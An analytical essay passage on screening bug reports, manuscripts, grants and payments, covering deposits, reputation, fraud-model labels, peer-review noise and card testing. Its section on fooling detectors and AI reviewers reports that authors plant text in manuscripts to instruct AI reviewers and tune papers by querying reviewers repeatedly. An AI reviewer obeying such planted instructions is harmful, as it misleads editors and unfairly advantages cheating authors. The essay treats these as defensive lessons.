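Google's experience suggests that money also matters. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source rewards program, which paid between $100 and $31,337. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that bogus reports had practically disappeared from curl since the spring.

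People reporting to Google could use the same improved tools as those reporting to curl, so the tools alone don't explain the difference. The rewards may have kept attracting careless submitters. But two programs are too few to draw a confident conclusion from, and they may define a bad report differently. Google may count a real but harmless bug as invalid, whereas Stenberg calls curl's reports typically accurate even though AI tools still confuse ordinary bugs with vulnerabilities.

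Stopping rewards also takes money away from careful researchers. Google limited this by continuing to accept supply-chain reports, which concern tampering with software before it reaches users. It also pointed researchers to its other programs, including one that rewards patches. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused in spring 2026 after years of spending 80% of its payouts on discoveries and 20% on fixes, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Now that AI has made flaws easier to find, paying more for fixes would make sense.

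curl's maintainers are still overwhelmed even without a bounty. The project received about six reports a month up to 2024, more than one a day by May 2026, and about ten a day during one stretch in October, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, told subscribers. In July it refused all vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers felt immediate relief, Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote, and nobody bought a contract to get around the closure.

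Since October 26, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix them, though attackers will also have slightly longer to exploit them. This policy spreads the work among more people but charges no one for it. A charge for bogus reports would have done little for curl by then, since most of its work came from accurate ones.

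### Fees and refundable deposits

A charge affects submitters differently depending on how often they are right. Suppose curl had kept its average reward of $1,220 but required a $100 deposit, which submitters lost if their report was bogus.

| Chance that a report is valid | Expected gain with the reward alone | With the reward and a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12 | −$87 |
| 5% | $61 | −$34 |
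| 15% | $183 | $98 |
| 50% | $610 | $560 |

With the deposit, careless reporters lose money on average, while a careful researcher keeps most of her reward. Ending the bounty reduces all four gains to zero. But a deposit works only if the submitter has something to gain. A volunteer who reports a flaw for nothing is unlikely to risk $100 on whether the maintainer agrees with her, so curl couldn't simply add a deposit now.

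Journals can offer publication as the reward. At the invented journal, 300 of 1,000 monthly manuscripts are bad, and each wastes 6 hours. If an hour is worth $50, the waste comes to $90,000 a month. A flat submission fee of $90 would cover it, but people who submit good manuscripts would pay $63,000 of the total. If the journal instead charged a $300 deposit and refunded it for good manuscripts, only people who submit bad ones would pay.

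Everyone would still have to pay the $300 up front. A well-funded laboratory would hardly notice, but for a student in a poor country it could be more than a month's income. A paper mill can add the deposit to its price. The deposit might therefore keep out honest authors who can't afford it without stopping dishonest ones who can. The journal could waive it for authors in poorer countries, but it would have to check who qualified, and mills would look for customers in those countries.

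The journal also has to decide which submissions forfeit the deposit. If it kept the deposit after every rejection, it would be charging authors for an editor's opinion. It would be fair to keep the deposit only when a manuscript contains an invented reference, but that happens only about four times a month, so the journal would collect $1,200 toward a $90,000 cost. Deposits suit security reports better because the verdict depends less on opinion.

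A submitter who loses her deposit can dispute the card payment, and the journal, as the merchant, then has a chargeback to contest. Fees also give a journal a reason to attract more submissions, including hopeless ones.

### Separating the accuser from the judge

In a card dispute, the cardholder makes the accusation, the merchant answers it, and Visa can rule on it without having lost any money itself. In most places that screen submissions, the same small group of reviewers loses time to a bad submission, accuses the submitter and decides the penalty. If a journal also keeps the deposits of submitters it penalizes, it makes money each time it rules against one.

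Mistakes would be common even with honest reviewers. If they wrongly judged 5% of the journal's 700 good manuscripts a month to be bad, 35 authors a month would lose their deposits unfairly. If a second reader had to agree, and made independent mistakes at the same rate, that number would fall to about two. The second reader shouldn't know the first one's verdict, and both should get the same pay whatever they decide. Lost deposits could go to a charity that neither the journal nor its reviewers control.

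The accused also needs a chance to reply before the penalty takes effect. An author accused of inventing a reference should be able to clear herself without a formal appeal by producing a copy of the source within 30 days, the same time a merchant gets to respond to a chargeback.

Publishing decisions can partly replace an independent judge. curl wants every report made public once the team has dealt with it, including rejected ones, so anyone can see whether the maintainers treated the submitter fairly. One of Stenberg's complaints about GitHub was that it had no way to publish invalid reports. Journals can't publish rejected manuscripts, because authors submit them in confidence, but journals could publish how many penalties they imposed, for which faults, and how many they reversed on appeal.

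### Reputation points and fresh accounts

Reputation costs no money, so it avoids some of the unfairness of deposits. Stenberg expects that curl will eventually need to consider how people have behaved in other projects. He would also like to limit how often an account can report and how new it can be.

People can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Suppose a platform gives each account 10 points, deducts 5 for each bogus report and blocks the account at zero. Each account can then submit two bogus reports. If opening a new account takes five minutes, the submitter loses only five minutes for two reports that may have taken up 16 hours of a maintainer's time.

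A platform can generally penalize an account only by taking away its advantages over a new one. Losing points matters to a researcher who has spent years earning faster responses and higher limits, but hardly matters to someone who started yesterday. The platform can make new accounts less useful, for example by starting them at zero points and allowing one report at a time. These restrictions make starting over less attractive, but they also hold back honest newcomers.

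An identity check makes it harder to start over under a new identity, without lowering newcomers' scores. It doesn't stop mills that recruit new customers, each with a real name and a clean record.

### Making institutions answerable

An institution can't open a new account as easily as a person can. If a funder held universities responsible for their researchers' applications, a university that let through too many careless ones would put its own record at risk, as an acquirer does.

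Funders are in the best position to try this, because university research offices often submit or approve their staff's applications, and universities already sign contracts to receive grants. Instead of charging money, a funder could take away some of a university's places in the next competition if too many of its applications contained invented references. That would give the research office a reason to check references before applications went out.

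The funder would need to set a minimum count, as Visa does. Suppose 2% of applications contain a provable fault at both a small college that sends 20 a year and a university that sends 1,000. If the limit were 5%, the college would reach it with one faulty application, which would happen in about a third of years. The university would need 50 faulty applications but would normally have about 20, so it would almost never reach the limit by chance. The funder could pool several years of the college's results or give it a warning the first time.

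Institutional liability could also make universities too cautious. A research office that pays for mistakes but gets little credit for an unusual idea may hold back applications from junior researchers and approve those from well-known professors. Acquirers similarly refuse honest merchants in risky trades. Limiting the charge to faults that anyone can check would reduce this risk, because the office could check an application's references without judging its ideas.

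Journals have less leverage because authors usually submit their papers themselves. A journal can report serious misconduct to the author's university, but the university faces no automatic penalty if it ignores the report. Large publishers might be able to write a penalty into their contracts with universities, such as the loss of a discount on publication fees. A small journal would find it hard to negotiate anything similar.

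In software, an employer could be held responsible for reports that its staff or its AI agents send in its name. For most other submitters, only the platform could be held responsible. GitHub and HackerOne decide who can open an account, but maintainers lose time on the bogus reports those accounts send. If a platform owed a project even $8 for each proven bogus report, it would have a reason to look for people opening accounts in bulk. Volunteer maintainers have little power to demand this, but large companies that pay for a platform's services might have more.

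Independent researchers have no institution to answer for them. Card companies partly solve this problem for small merchants by letting them join through a payment company that vouches for many of them at once. A scientific society could vouch for independent authors in the same way, checking a paper's references for a small fee and risking its own standing if it checked them badly.

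## Learning from outcomes that arrive late and only for accepted cases

The people who run an intake point can penalize careless submitters or improve their screening only if they find out which submissions were bad. An *outcome label* is later evidence of whether a case was good or bad, such as a chargeback. Fraud teams use these labels to measure their current model and train the next one, but the labels arrive late, and never arrive for payments the team blocked.

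### Waiting for the chargebacks

A fraudulent payment can look genuine for weeks because the cardholder hasn't read her statement. In an example Manapat gave from Stripe, a team building a model on December 31 trains it on payments from January to September and tests it on October's. The team leaves out November and December to give disputes 60 days to come in. Some still arrive too late, since Visa usually allows 120 days to file one. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for a fraud label at 30 to 180 days.

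A longer buffer gives more accurate labels but older data. If a fifth of disputes took more than 60 days to arrive, a 60-day buffer would leave a fifth of the newest frauds in the training data labelled as genuine payments. Waiting 120 days would correct most of those labels, but the training data would then include nothing from the past four months.

In the meantime, a team can watch for changes in its scores or in the payments themselves. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on 1.37 million loans. The monitors reacted to changes in the borrowers' details, but when only the loans' outcomes changed, every measure stayed exactly the same because the measures don't use outcomes. In the same way, an editor who tracks the length and readability of manuscripts wouldn't notice if more authors began inventing their data.

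Some labels arrive sooner than chargebacks. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes separate predictions for whether a card is stolen, whether the payment will end in a fraud dispute, and whether it will trigger an early warning from the card network. The networks provide no labels for card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own.

### A model that got worse after a year

Manapat's team used its first model to block every payment that scored above 50. A year later, the team trained a new model on newer payments, with the same features and algorithm. The new model did much worse in testing and then in live use. Manapat attributes the drop to the first model having blocked fraud all year. He agrees that fraudsters adapt, but he doesn't think this explains such a large drop.

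Because blocked payments never get labels, the most obvious frauds disappear from the next set of training data. Suppose the old model blocked nearly every payment from an internet address where ten cards had been used. The few that remained in the data might be mostly genuine, perhaps from students on a campus network. A new model would learn that many cards at one address are harmless, and once it replaced the old model, thieves could use that method again. Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, which also describes Stripe's system, warns that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud.

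This explanation is plausible, but Manapat gives no figures for the drop and describes no experiment that separated the two causes. The test itself may also have caused some of the poor test result, because October's payments were missing the easy frauds too. The poor results in live use are harder to explain that way.

Journals can easily make a worse mistake than fraud teams, who at least know that they have no label for a blocked payment. A journal that trains software on its editors' decisions labels every rejected manuscript as bad, including the good ones.

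### Letting some suspicious payments through

Manapat's remedy is a *let-through sample*, a random share of the cases the team would normally reject, which it accepts to see their outcomes. In his invented example, 900,000 of 1,000,000 payments score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. The team also lets through a random 5% of the 100,000 payments that score above 50, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent.

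Each payment in the sample represents 20 payments with high scores, so the team can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent:

precision = 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

Without the sample, the team would know only about the 10,000 frauds it had missed. The team can also train its next model on all 905,000 payments with known outcomes, giving each of the 5,000 sampled payments a weight of 20.

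Stripe now says it blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, half the rate it published around 2023. To estimate this rate, a company needs something like a sample of payments that it would normally block but lets through.

The sample can be expensive. If each fraud loses $95 and each genuine sale earns $20, as in the earlier examples, letting through these 5,000 payments would cost $360,000. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month, which would pay for about 139 payments. If 80% of those were fraudulent, the model's precision would probably be between 73% and 87%, and its recall between 88% and 90%. Those ranges are narrow enough to monitor the model, but 139 payments are far too few to train a new one.

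A team can get more from its budget by sampling unevenly. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through teaches the team little, while one that scores 51 could easily be genuine. Manapat therefore lets through a larger share of payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the very top. Each payment's weight is one divided by its probability of being let through. He illustrates the calculation with four payments:

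| Score | Probability of letting it through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Genuine | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Genuine | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of that, so the current threshold has a precision of 56%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. Four payments are too few to draw conclusions from, but with millions, a team can use the same method to test thresholds and models it has never deployed.

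Very large weights make the estimates unstable. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of being let through counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's 90-day measures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. The cases also have to be independent. Since a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, Manapat recommends letting through all the attempts in one checkout session or none of them. A journal should similarly treat several versions of one manuscript as a single case.

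### Quick labels from investigators and slow ones from customers

Banks also get some labels within a day, from investigators who phone cardholders. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied how to combine these labels with slower reports from customers. They used more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, from 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. They counted any payment still undisputed by then as genuine.

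Investigators' labels are recent but cover only the cards that the model scored as most suspicious. The delayed labels are older but cover all payments. If the two were pooled, labels from the 100 cards investigators check each day would be far outnumbered by those from about 185,000 daily payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, and averaged the two fraud probabilities. The table shows the share of the 100 cards checked each day that had fraud on them.

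| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 35% | 37% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% |
| All labels from the past week, with no delay | 25% | 30% |
| Both kinds of label pooled | 22% | 25% |
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% |

In 2014–15, investigators using the averaged models would have found 37 fraudulent cards a day, compared with 25 using the pooled model. The averaged models also did better than a model given every label immediately, which is unrealistic. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that a model learns to rank the riskiest cards better if it gives more weight to similarly risky cases. The model trained only on investigators' labels was the worst of the five at ranking payments in general.

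They also tried to correct for the investigators' selective checking by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be checked. This reduced the investigator-only model's precision in 2014–15 from 32% to 26%. Investigators are most likely to check the riskiest payments, so the correction gave these important cases the least weight. Stripe's situation is different because it chooses cases at random, with probabilities it sets itself.

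*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tested whether investigators should also check some random payments. The team included two of the earlier researchers and used data on 12 million payments over 60 days. Using 5 of the 100 daily checks on random payments gave worse results than checking only the riskiest. This isn't surprising, since five random checks a day would find about one fraud every 100 days. The team got better results by adding 1,000 random payments to each day's training data and assuming, without checking, that they were genuine. This improved precision by about 6%.

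A journal can't make the same assumption, because 300 of 1,000 random manuscripts at the invented journal are bad, while only about two of the 1,000 payments would be fraudulent. The journal would learn much more from random checks, though, because five random manuscripts would include one or two bad ones on average. It could also copy the idea of separate models by keeping first readers' quick verdicts apart from the referees' reports that arrive months later.

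### Outcomes for manuscripts, code and grants

Nothing that happens to a submission is as clear as a chargeback, even allowing for cardholders' false disputes.

| Possible label | Usual delay | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Years | Few people look for errors, and they look mostly at prominent papers |
| Citations | Years | Famous authors and busy fields get more |
| Publication elsewhere | Months to years | The other journal may be less strict, and some authors give up |
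| Merged code | Days to months | It shows what the maintainer decided, not how well the code worked |
| Reverted code | Weeks to months | Only merged code can be reverted, and some faults go unnoticed |
| Confirmed security flaw | Hours to weeks | Somebody has to investigate the report |
| Completed grant | Years | Only funded projects can finish, and most of them do |

Citations are a particularly awkward label because the acceptance decision affects them. Acceptance by a prominent journal brings a paper more readers and therefore more citations. If accepted papers are cited more than rejected ones, the editors may have chosen well, or acceptance itself may have caused the difference.

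Publication elsewhere is a useful outcome to track because it also covers rejected manuscripts. A year after rejecting a batch, a journal can search for their titles and authors to see which have been published and where. Security teams can learn from duplicates in a similar way. When a later report leads to a confirmed flaw, the team can check whether it dismissed an earlier report of the same flaw. This takes very little work at a project like curl, which receives many duplicates.

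### How often experts disagree

Most of these labels depend on somebody's judgment, and experts often disagree. The AI conference NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice by having two committees review the same papers independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger experiment, from 2021. The committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

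The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, and 14.9% of those that one rejected were accepted by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. The 2014 experiment gave similar results on 166 papers, so there is no clear sign that the conference's growth in between made its decisions less consistent.

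Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions that a committee had marked as close calls count as agreeing with the neighboring category. But the committees agreed even less about the best papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, used these experiments to build a model of peer review. Each review score is the paper's quality plus random noise, and the noise has 2.45 times the variance of quality. If two separate groups of n reviewers average their scores, the correlation between the two averages is

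1 / (1 + 2.45/n)

The correlation is 0.55 with three reviewers in each group, which matches the 2014 experiment. It falls to 0.29 with one, so a single reviewer's opinion is a poor label for training software. It rises to 0.77 with eight, but at two hours a review, each group would need 16 hours for every paper. Even then, the average measures only what reviewers agree on, so a prejudice they all share counts as quality in this model.

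Noisy decisions also make a submitter's record less informative. After three simulated conferences, authors with an accepted paper were only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than those without one. That result depends on assumptions about how much authors differ, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on one past acceptance.

Grant panels have a harder task because they judge work that nobody has done yet. Some related evidence comes from the ALMA observatory, where applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, these rankings varied about as much as the scores panel members gave independently before meeting. The comparison covered more than 8,000 proposals, but ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so it isn't a clean test of who judges better. Telescope proposals are also shorter than most grant applications.

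### Two conferences that checked their early rejections

IJCAI, another large AI conference, used a real let-through sample in 2020. Seven to ten senior reviewers spent 5 to 10 minutes on each paper and voted on whether it deserved full review, and an area chair then decided. The chairs chose 2,268 papers for early rejection, but Bessiere sent a random 100 of them to full review under different senior reviewers and chairs (Bessiere, 2021, *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*).

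Eight of the 100 were accepted, compared with 24% of the papers that passed the early check normally. This suggests that about 180 of the 2,268 would have been accepted after full review, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 340. But acceptance doesn't prove that early rejection was a mistake. Bessiere read the reviews of the eight papers and found that only two were clearly positive. He thought four could have gone either way and saw little reason to accept the other two.

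The sample also suggested where the mistakes came from, since most voters had supported both of the clearly good papers but an area chair had overruled them. Bessiere considered a rule to send a paper to full review if about two-thirds of voters supported it. The rule would have let through 12 of the 100 sampled papers, including those two.

Weighting gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Each sampled paper represents about 23 early rejections, so the two good ones represent about 45. The rule would also have rejected 18 papers that the conference eventually accepted. The estimated gain of 45 is larger than the loss of 18, but the evidence is weak because the 45 is extrapolated from just two papers.

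AAAI, a similar conference, rejected 2,615 of its 7,133 submissions in 2021 after two reviews. It sent 231 papers on to the next stage regardless of their scores because they had missing reviews or unsure reviewers, and 16 of them were accepted. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) uses the later reviews of those 231 papers to estimate that 2.9% of the early rejections, or about 76 papers, might eventually have been accepted. The 231 papers weren't chosen at random and may differ from the rest. According to the same paper, a random sample would be the cleanest way to get this estimate.

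### An audit of the journal's returned manuscripts

The invented journal could check its rejections more easily by having an editor read a random sample of them. Under one of the earlier plans, it returned 194 flagged manuscripts unread each month. If the editor reads 50 of these and finds 3 good ones, the best estimate is that 6% of the flagged manuscripts are good, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%.

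The audit is precise enough to rule out sending flagged manuscripts straight to referees. That makes sense only if a flagged manuscript's chance of being good is above 33%, and even the top of the interval is far below that. But the audit can't show whether flagged or unflagged manuscripts should get priority for first looks. Flagged ones should if more than about 7.4% of them are good, and the interval extends well to both sides of that figure. Even if six months of audits found the same 6%, the interval would be about 4–9%, which still includes 7.4%.

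The editor's own mistakes matter as well. If she wrongly judges 10% of bad manuscripts to be good, she would find about five "good" ones among 50 bad ones, so her three could all be errors. Let q be the share she calls good and e her error rate on both good and bad manuscripts. The corrected share of good manuscripts is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q is 6%, an error rate of 2% gives a corrected estimate of about 4%, and an error rate of 6% gives zero. A second independent reader would help, as one does for first looks.

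The readers also shouldn't know which manuscripts the journal returned, since they may hesitate to contradict a colleague. To hide this, the journal can mix the 50 with another 50 that it sent to referees. If two readers each spend ten minutes on every manuscript, they would need about 33 hours in total, so a journal with 100 hours a month for first looks might do this once a quarter.

The journal can also read a larger share of the manuscripts that were close to the cutoff, as Stripe does with payments, but it must then weight the results. Suppose 60 of the 194 were close, and the readers check 30 of those and 20 of the other 134. If they find three good manuscripts, all among the 30 close ones, each represents two, so the estimate is 6 good manuscripts out of 194, or 3%. Dividing 3 by 50 would give 6%, about double the weighted estimate.

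### What partial lotteries can show

Random selection is easier to justify when a funder has more good proposals than money. Some funders, including the British Academy, already draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Drawing lots can be fairer than asking a panel to rank nearly equal proposals that it can't separate, and it also produces useful data.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals and 100 grants. The panel funds its 60 favorites, rejects 820, and awards the other 40 grants by lottery among the 120 proposals it can't choose between. A few years later, the funder can compare the 40 lottery winners with the 80 losers. Since chance decided who won, any difference beyond random variation comes from the grant, not the panel's choice. The funder can also check whether the panel's scores predicted which winners did well. If they didn't, the panel may be wasting time on fine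 distinctions.

One round wouldn't show much, because if about half of each group achieved some result, such as publishing an important paper, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The funder would need to combine several rounds and then wait for the projects to finish.

The lottery also gives no information about the 820 rejected proposals. They had no chance of winning, so weighting can't correct for their absence. The funder could give a few grants at random to rejected proposals, but each label would be expensive, since the average award in the latest ERC Starting Grant round is about €1.6 million. Sending a sample to a second panel would be much cheaper, but it would show only whether the panels agreed, not how the projects would have turned out.

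Lotteries could also encourage more applications. Nearly all applications to the RoRI funders pass the quality threshold. If every application that passes has an equal chance, people can improve their odds by submitting more plausible proposals, so a lottery probably needs a limit on applications per person.

### Who bears the cost of a let-through sample

When a payment company knowingly lets a fraudulent payment through, the merchant may lose the goods and the cardholder has to dispute the charge. The company gets most of the benefit, so it should probably refund the merchant from its testing budget.

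Letting through a sample of flagged manuscripts is less risky because they go to referees, not into print. But it takes referees' unpaid time. If the invented journal sent 10 of its 194 flagged manuscripts to full review each month, about nine would be bad, and reviewing them would waste roughly 56 hours. One reader can audit 50 manuscripts in about 8 hours. Full review may occasionally be worth the extra time, since referees can find problems that a ten-minute look would miss.

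The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is a good example of how to treat authors fairly. An ethics board approved it, and the organizers announced in the call for papers that they would run randomized experiments on the review process. The conference accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either recommended it and neither found a fatal flaw. As a result, it accepted 92 more papers. It also rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered their flaws fatal, but on the whole authors in the experiment gained from the second chance. Authors outside the experiment had only one chance, a mild unfairness that any let-through sample shares.

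A journal should also use randomization only to send some likely rejections to referees, which helps the authors. Rejecting promising manuscripts at random would harm authors and teach the journal little, because it can already see how the manuscripts it accepts turn out.

For software, a let-through sample should mean only that a person examines the submission, because merging suspicious code to see what happens could put users at risk. A security team can reopen a few dismissed reports each month. Ten reports at two to eight hours each would take 20 to 80 hours, so a small project should start with those that describe the most serious flaws. It can't assume that the share of real flaws among these reports is typical of all its dismissals, but it may find a dangerous flaw before an attacker does.

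## Responding when submitters adapt

Outcome labels reflect how people behaved under the old screening. Once a screen starts refusing their submissions, people change what they send, so last year's labels become less useful for judging next month's cases. Card companies see this most clearly in *card testing*, in which criminals make many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work.

### Card testing

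Card testers use a script to run stolen card numbers through an online checkout, then sell the working cards or use them for larger purchases. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, they make tiny payments because cardholders rarely notice them. They prefer to save a card to a customer account, which usually leaves nothing on the cardholder's statement.

A shop that normally gets 200 payment attempts a day, ten of them declined, might get 20,000 in an hour, most of them declined. Many are for small amounts under nonsensical names and email addresses. The shop can spot the attack within minutes, without waiting for chargebacks. But issuers notice the high decline rate and may refuse the shop's genuine customers even after the attack ends. Card networks can classify the shop as high-risk and raise its fees. The shop also pays a small network fee for each transaction. Stripe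 says an attack can bankrupt a small merchant within hours.

During a wave of card testing in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak. It sped up data delivery to its fraud models so that engineers could launch an improved model within an hour instead of a day or two. It also added dozens of limits on how many requests its system would process in a short period. Stripe reports that half as many attacks succeeded afterward, with no rise in the rate of wrongly blocked payments.

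Filtering by internet address rarely stops card testing by itself, because testers vary their methods. Stripe suggests combining controls. For example, a shop can accept the first attempt from an address without a check, then require a CAPTCHA for further attempts over the next several hours, so that most honest customers would never see one.

Controls can work even if testers find ways around them, as long as they make each attempt expensive enough. Suppose a working card sells for $10 and one stolen number in ten works, so an attempt earns $1 on average. Adding $1.50 to the cost of each attempt makes testing unprofitable, while adding five cents hardly matters.

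### Stripe's 2025 payments model

In 2025, Stripe announced a general model of payments trained on tens of billions of transactions. Its earlier, specialized models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years. Stripe said the new one raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight", a relative increase that matches the commonly quoted rise from 59% to 97%. On those figures, the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%.

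This is a large improvement, but the announcement doesn't include the new model's rate of wrongful blocks, and the figure covers only large businesses. An overnight result also measures the model against criminals who haven't had time to respond to it. The detection rate a year later would better show how well the model works once criminals adapt.

### Reviewing attacks and testing models silently

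Stripe's fraud team reconstructs past attacks to find new features and meets every week to discuss new trends, including what its researchers have found on the dark web. In 2022, it also redesigned its main fraud model, cutting training time by 85% to less than two hours. Engineers could then run several experiments in a working day instead of leaving one to run late into the night.

A team can test a new model silently, as it would a new rule. The old and new models both score every payment, but only the old one's score affects the decision. Similarly, merchants who haven't turned on Stripe's control against free-trial abuse can see which payments it would have blocked.

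Suppose that during a silent trial, the new model would have blocked 500 payments of about $100 that the old one let through, and 200 of them turn out to be fraudulent. With the earlier costs, blocking all 500 would have saved

200 × $95 − 300 × $20 = $13,000

The trial can't show what would have happened to payments that the old model blocked and the new one would accept, unless the team also lets a sample of blocked payments through. It also tests the new model only against people who have never had to get past it. Results often get worse once a model goes live, so the team should keep measuring them.

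A silent trial has to run long enough for chargebacks to arrive, which is far too slow during an attack, so a fraud team first needs a fixed rule or volume limit. A journal can usually wait. It could run a new check on every manuscript for three months, hide the results from its editors, and then compare them with the referees' reports.

### Features that are cheap or costly to fake

*Strategic classification* is the study of what happens when people change their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, one player publishes a rule, and the other then changes his features if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making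 the change.

The school can correct for this if it knows how many books parents will buy. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well, and every family is willing to buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school requires 150 books, a family with 100 will buy the rest and a family with 90 will give up. The school admits the right children, but many families have wasted money on books. The correction also fails if some families are willing to buy 150 books.

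The next table applies the idea to the invented journal, where 70% of manuscripts are good. It assumes the journal starts to favor manuscripts with polished English or with code that reproduces their results.

| | Good manuscripts with the feature | Bad manuscripts with the feature | Chance that a manuscript with the feature is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished English, before | 80% | 30% | 86% |
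| Polished English, after | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Working code, before | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Working code, after | 70% | 10% | 94% |

Working code still helps screeners judge a submission as long as faking a convincing result takes weeks, but polished English no longer does, because anyone can get it from a chatbot in a minute.

Some features are hard to fake because changing them would defeat the submitter's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but can't remove its link to a harmful website without making the message pointless. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers had only rough estimates of how hard it was for spammers to change each feature.

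The word "delve", a well-known sign of ChatGPT, may be an example of an easily checked feature losing its value. It appeared in 2.75% of surveyed scientific abstracts in 2024 but only 0.12% in incomplete data for 2026, according to TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key*. Authors may have learned to delete it, or newer models may use it less. Either way, an editor who still relied on it would now catch very few machine-generated abstracts.

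### Fooling detectors and AI reviewers

AI-text detectors face the same problem because wording is easy to change. Karr and colleagues put AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through commercial software that disguises machine writing. Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96% of them. Before the disguise, Pangram had missed 14–19% and GPTZero 38–44%. The researchers tested only one disguising product and didn't check whether the abstracts still made sense.

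AI-text detectors often flag text that a model has only edited, so an author who openly uses a chatbot to improve her English is more likely to be flagged than a cheat who disguises a fully generated text. If a journal punished authors for these flags, even honest authors would have a reason to disguise their writing.

AI reviewers can be fooled too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. Researchers have found text in public manuscripts meant to instruct an AI reviewer. In controlled studies, AI reviewers gave higher scores after changes in presentation alone, and they sometimes gave favorable reviews to papers describing experiments that never took place. An author who can query the same AI reviewer repeatedly can keep whatever changes raise the score.

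There is little evidence so far that such tricks have changed official decisions. Wang and colleagues also found few studies that track how authors respond to a new defense at a real conference or journal. But a defense that works against known tricks may fail later. One defense they describe caught many fixed attacks but became less effective when the attacker could adapt to it. An institution should therefore have someone try repeatedly to beat an AI reviewer before relying on it.

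In the earlier example of an invented journal, the AI first reader cleared 629 manuscripts a month, 12 of them bad. Suppose 40 of the 120 bad manuscripts it reads each month come from submitters who have learned how to get past it. It would clear all 40, plus 8 of the other 80, for a total of 48 bad manuscripts. The extra 36 would waste 216 hours of editors' and referees' time. A random sample of 50 cleared manuscripts would contain three or four bad ones instead of one, and the editor would probably need two or three months of samples to be sure that something had changed.

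It also helps to give reviewers evidence that is harder to fake than the paper, such as code, logs and records of each run. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, adding these materials raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%.

### How much to explain

Fraud teams can explain a decision to the merchant without explaining it to the person paying. Since 2020, Stripe has shown merchants which features of a payment contributed to a decline. A shop can use this information to help a genuine customer, while the person at the checkout may see only a general message. Detailed messages can help thieves, and Clover's *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud* notes that a card tester learns something about the card from a message that the address didn't match.

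An editor can explain a rejection only to the author, who may or may not be honest. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and people can infer them from past decisions. Secrecy can also increase the screener's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule as responding to a weighted average of earlier ones. The worst-case number of mistakes can then be several times higher than if the rule were public.

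But publishing everything isn't always best either. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers how much a screener should reveal about its rule, using job interviews as an example. Applicants who know that an interview could cover either of two subjects have to prepare for both, which is easier for people who already know both. Similarly, a journal could announce that it will check each manuscript's references, data or code, without saying which. Authors who prepare for all three checks will have done what the journal wants. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes another approach, in which a screener releases information gradually so that qualified people can pass before unqualified people learn enough to cheat.

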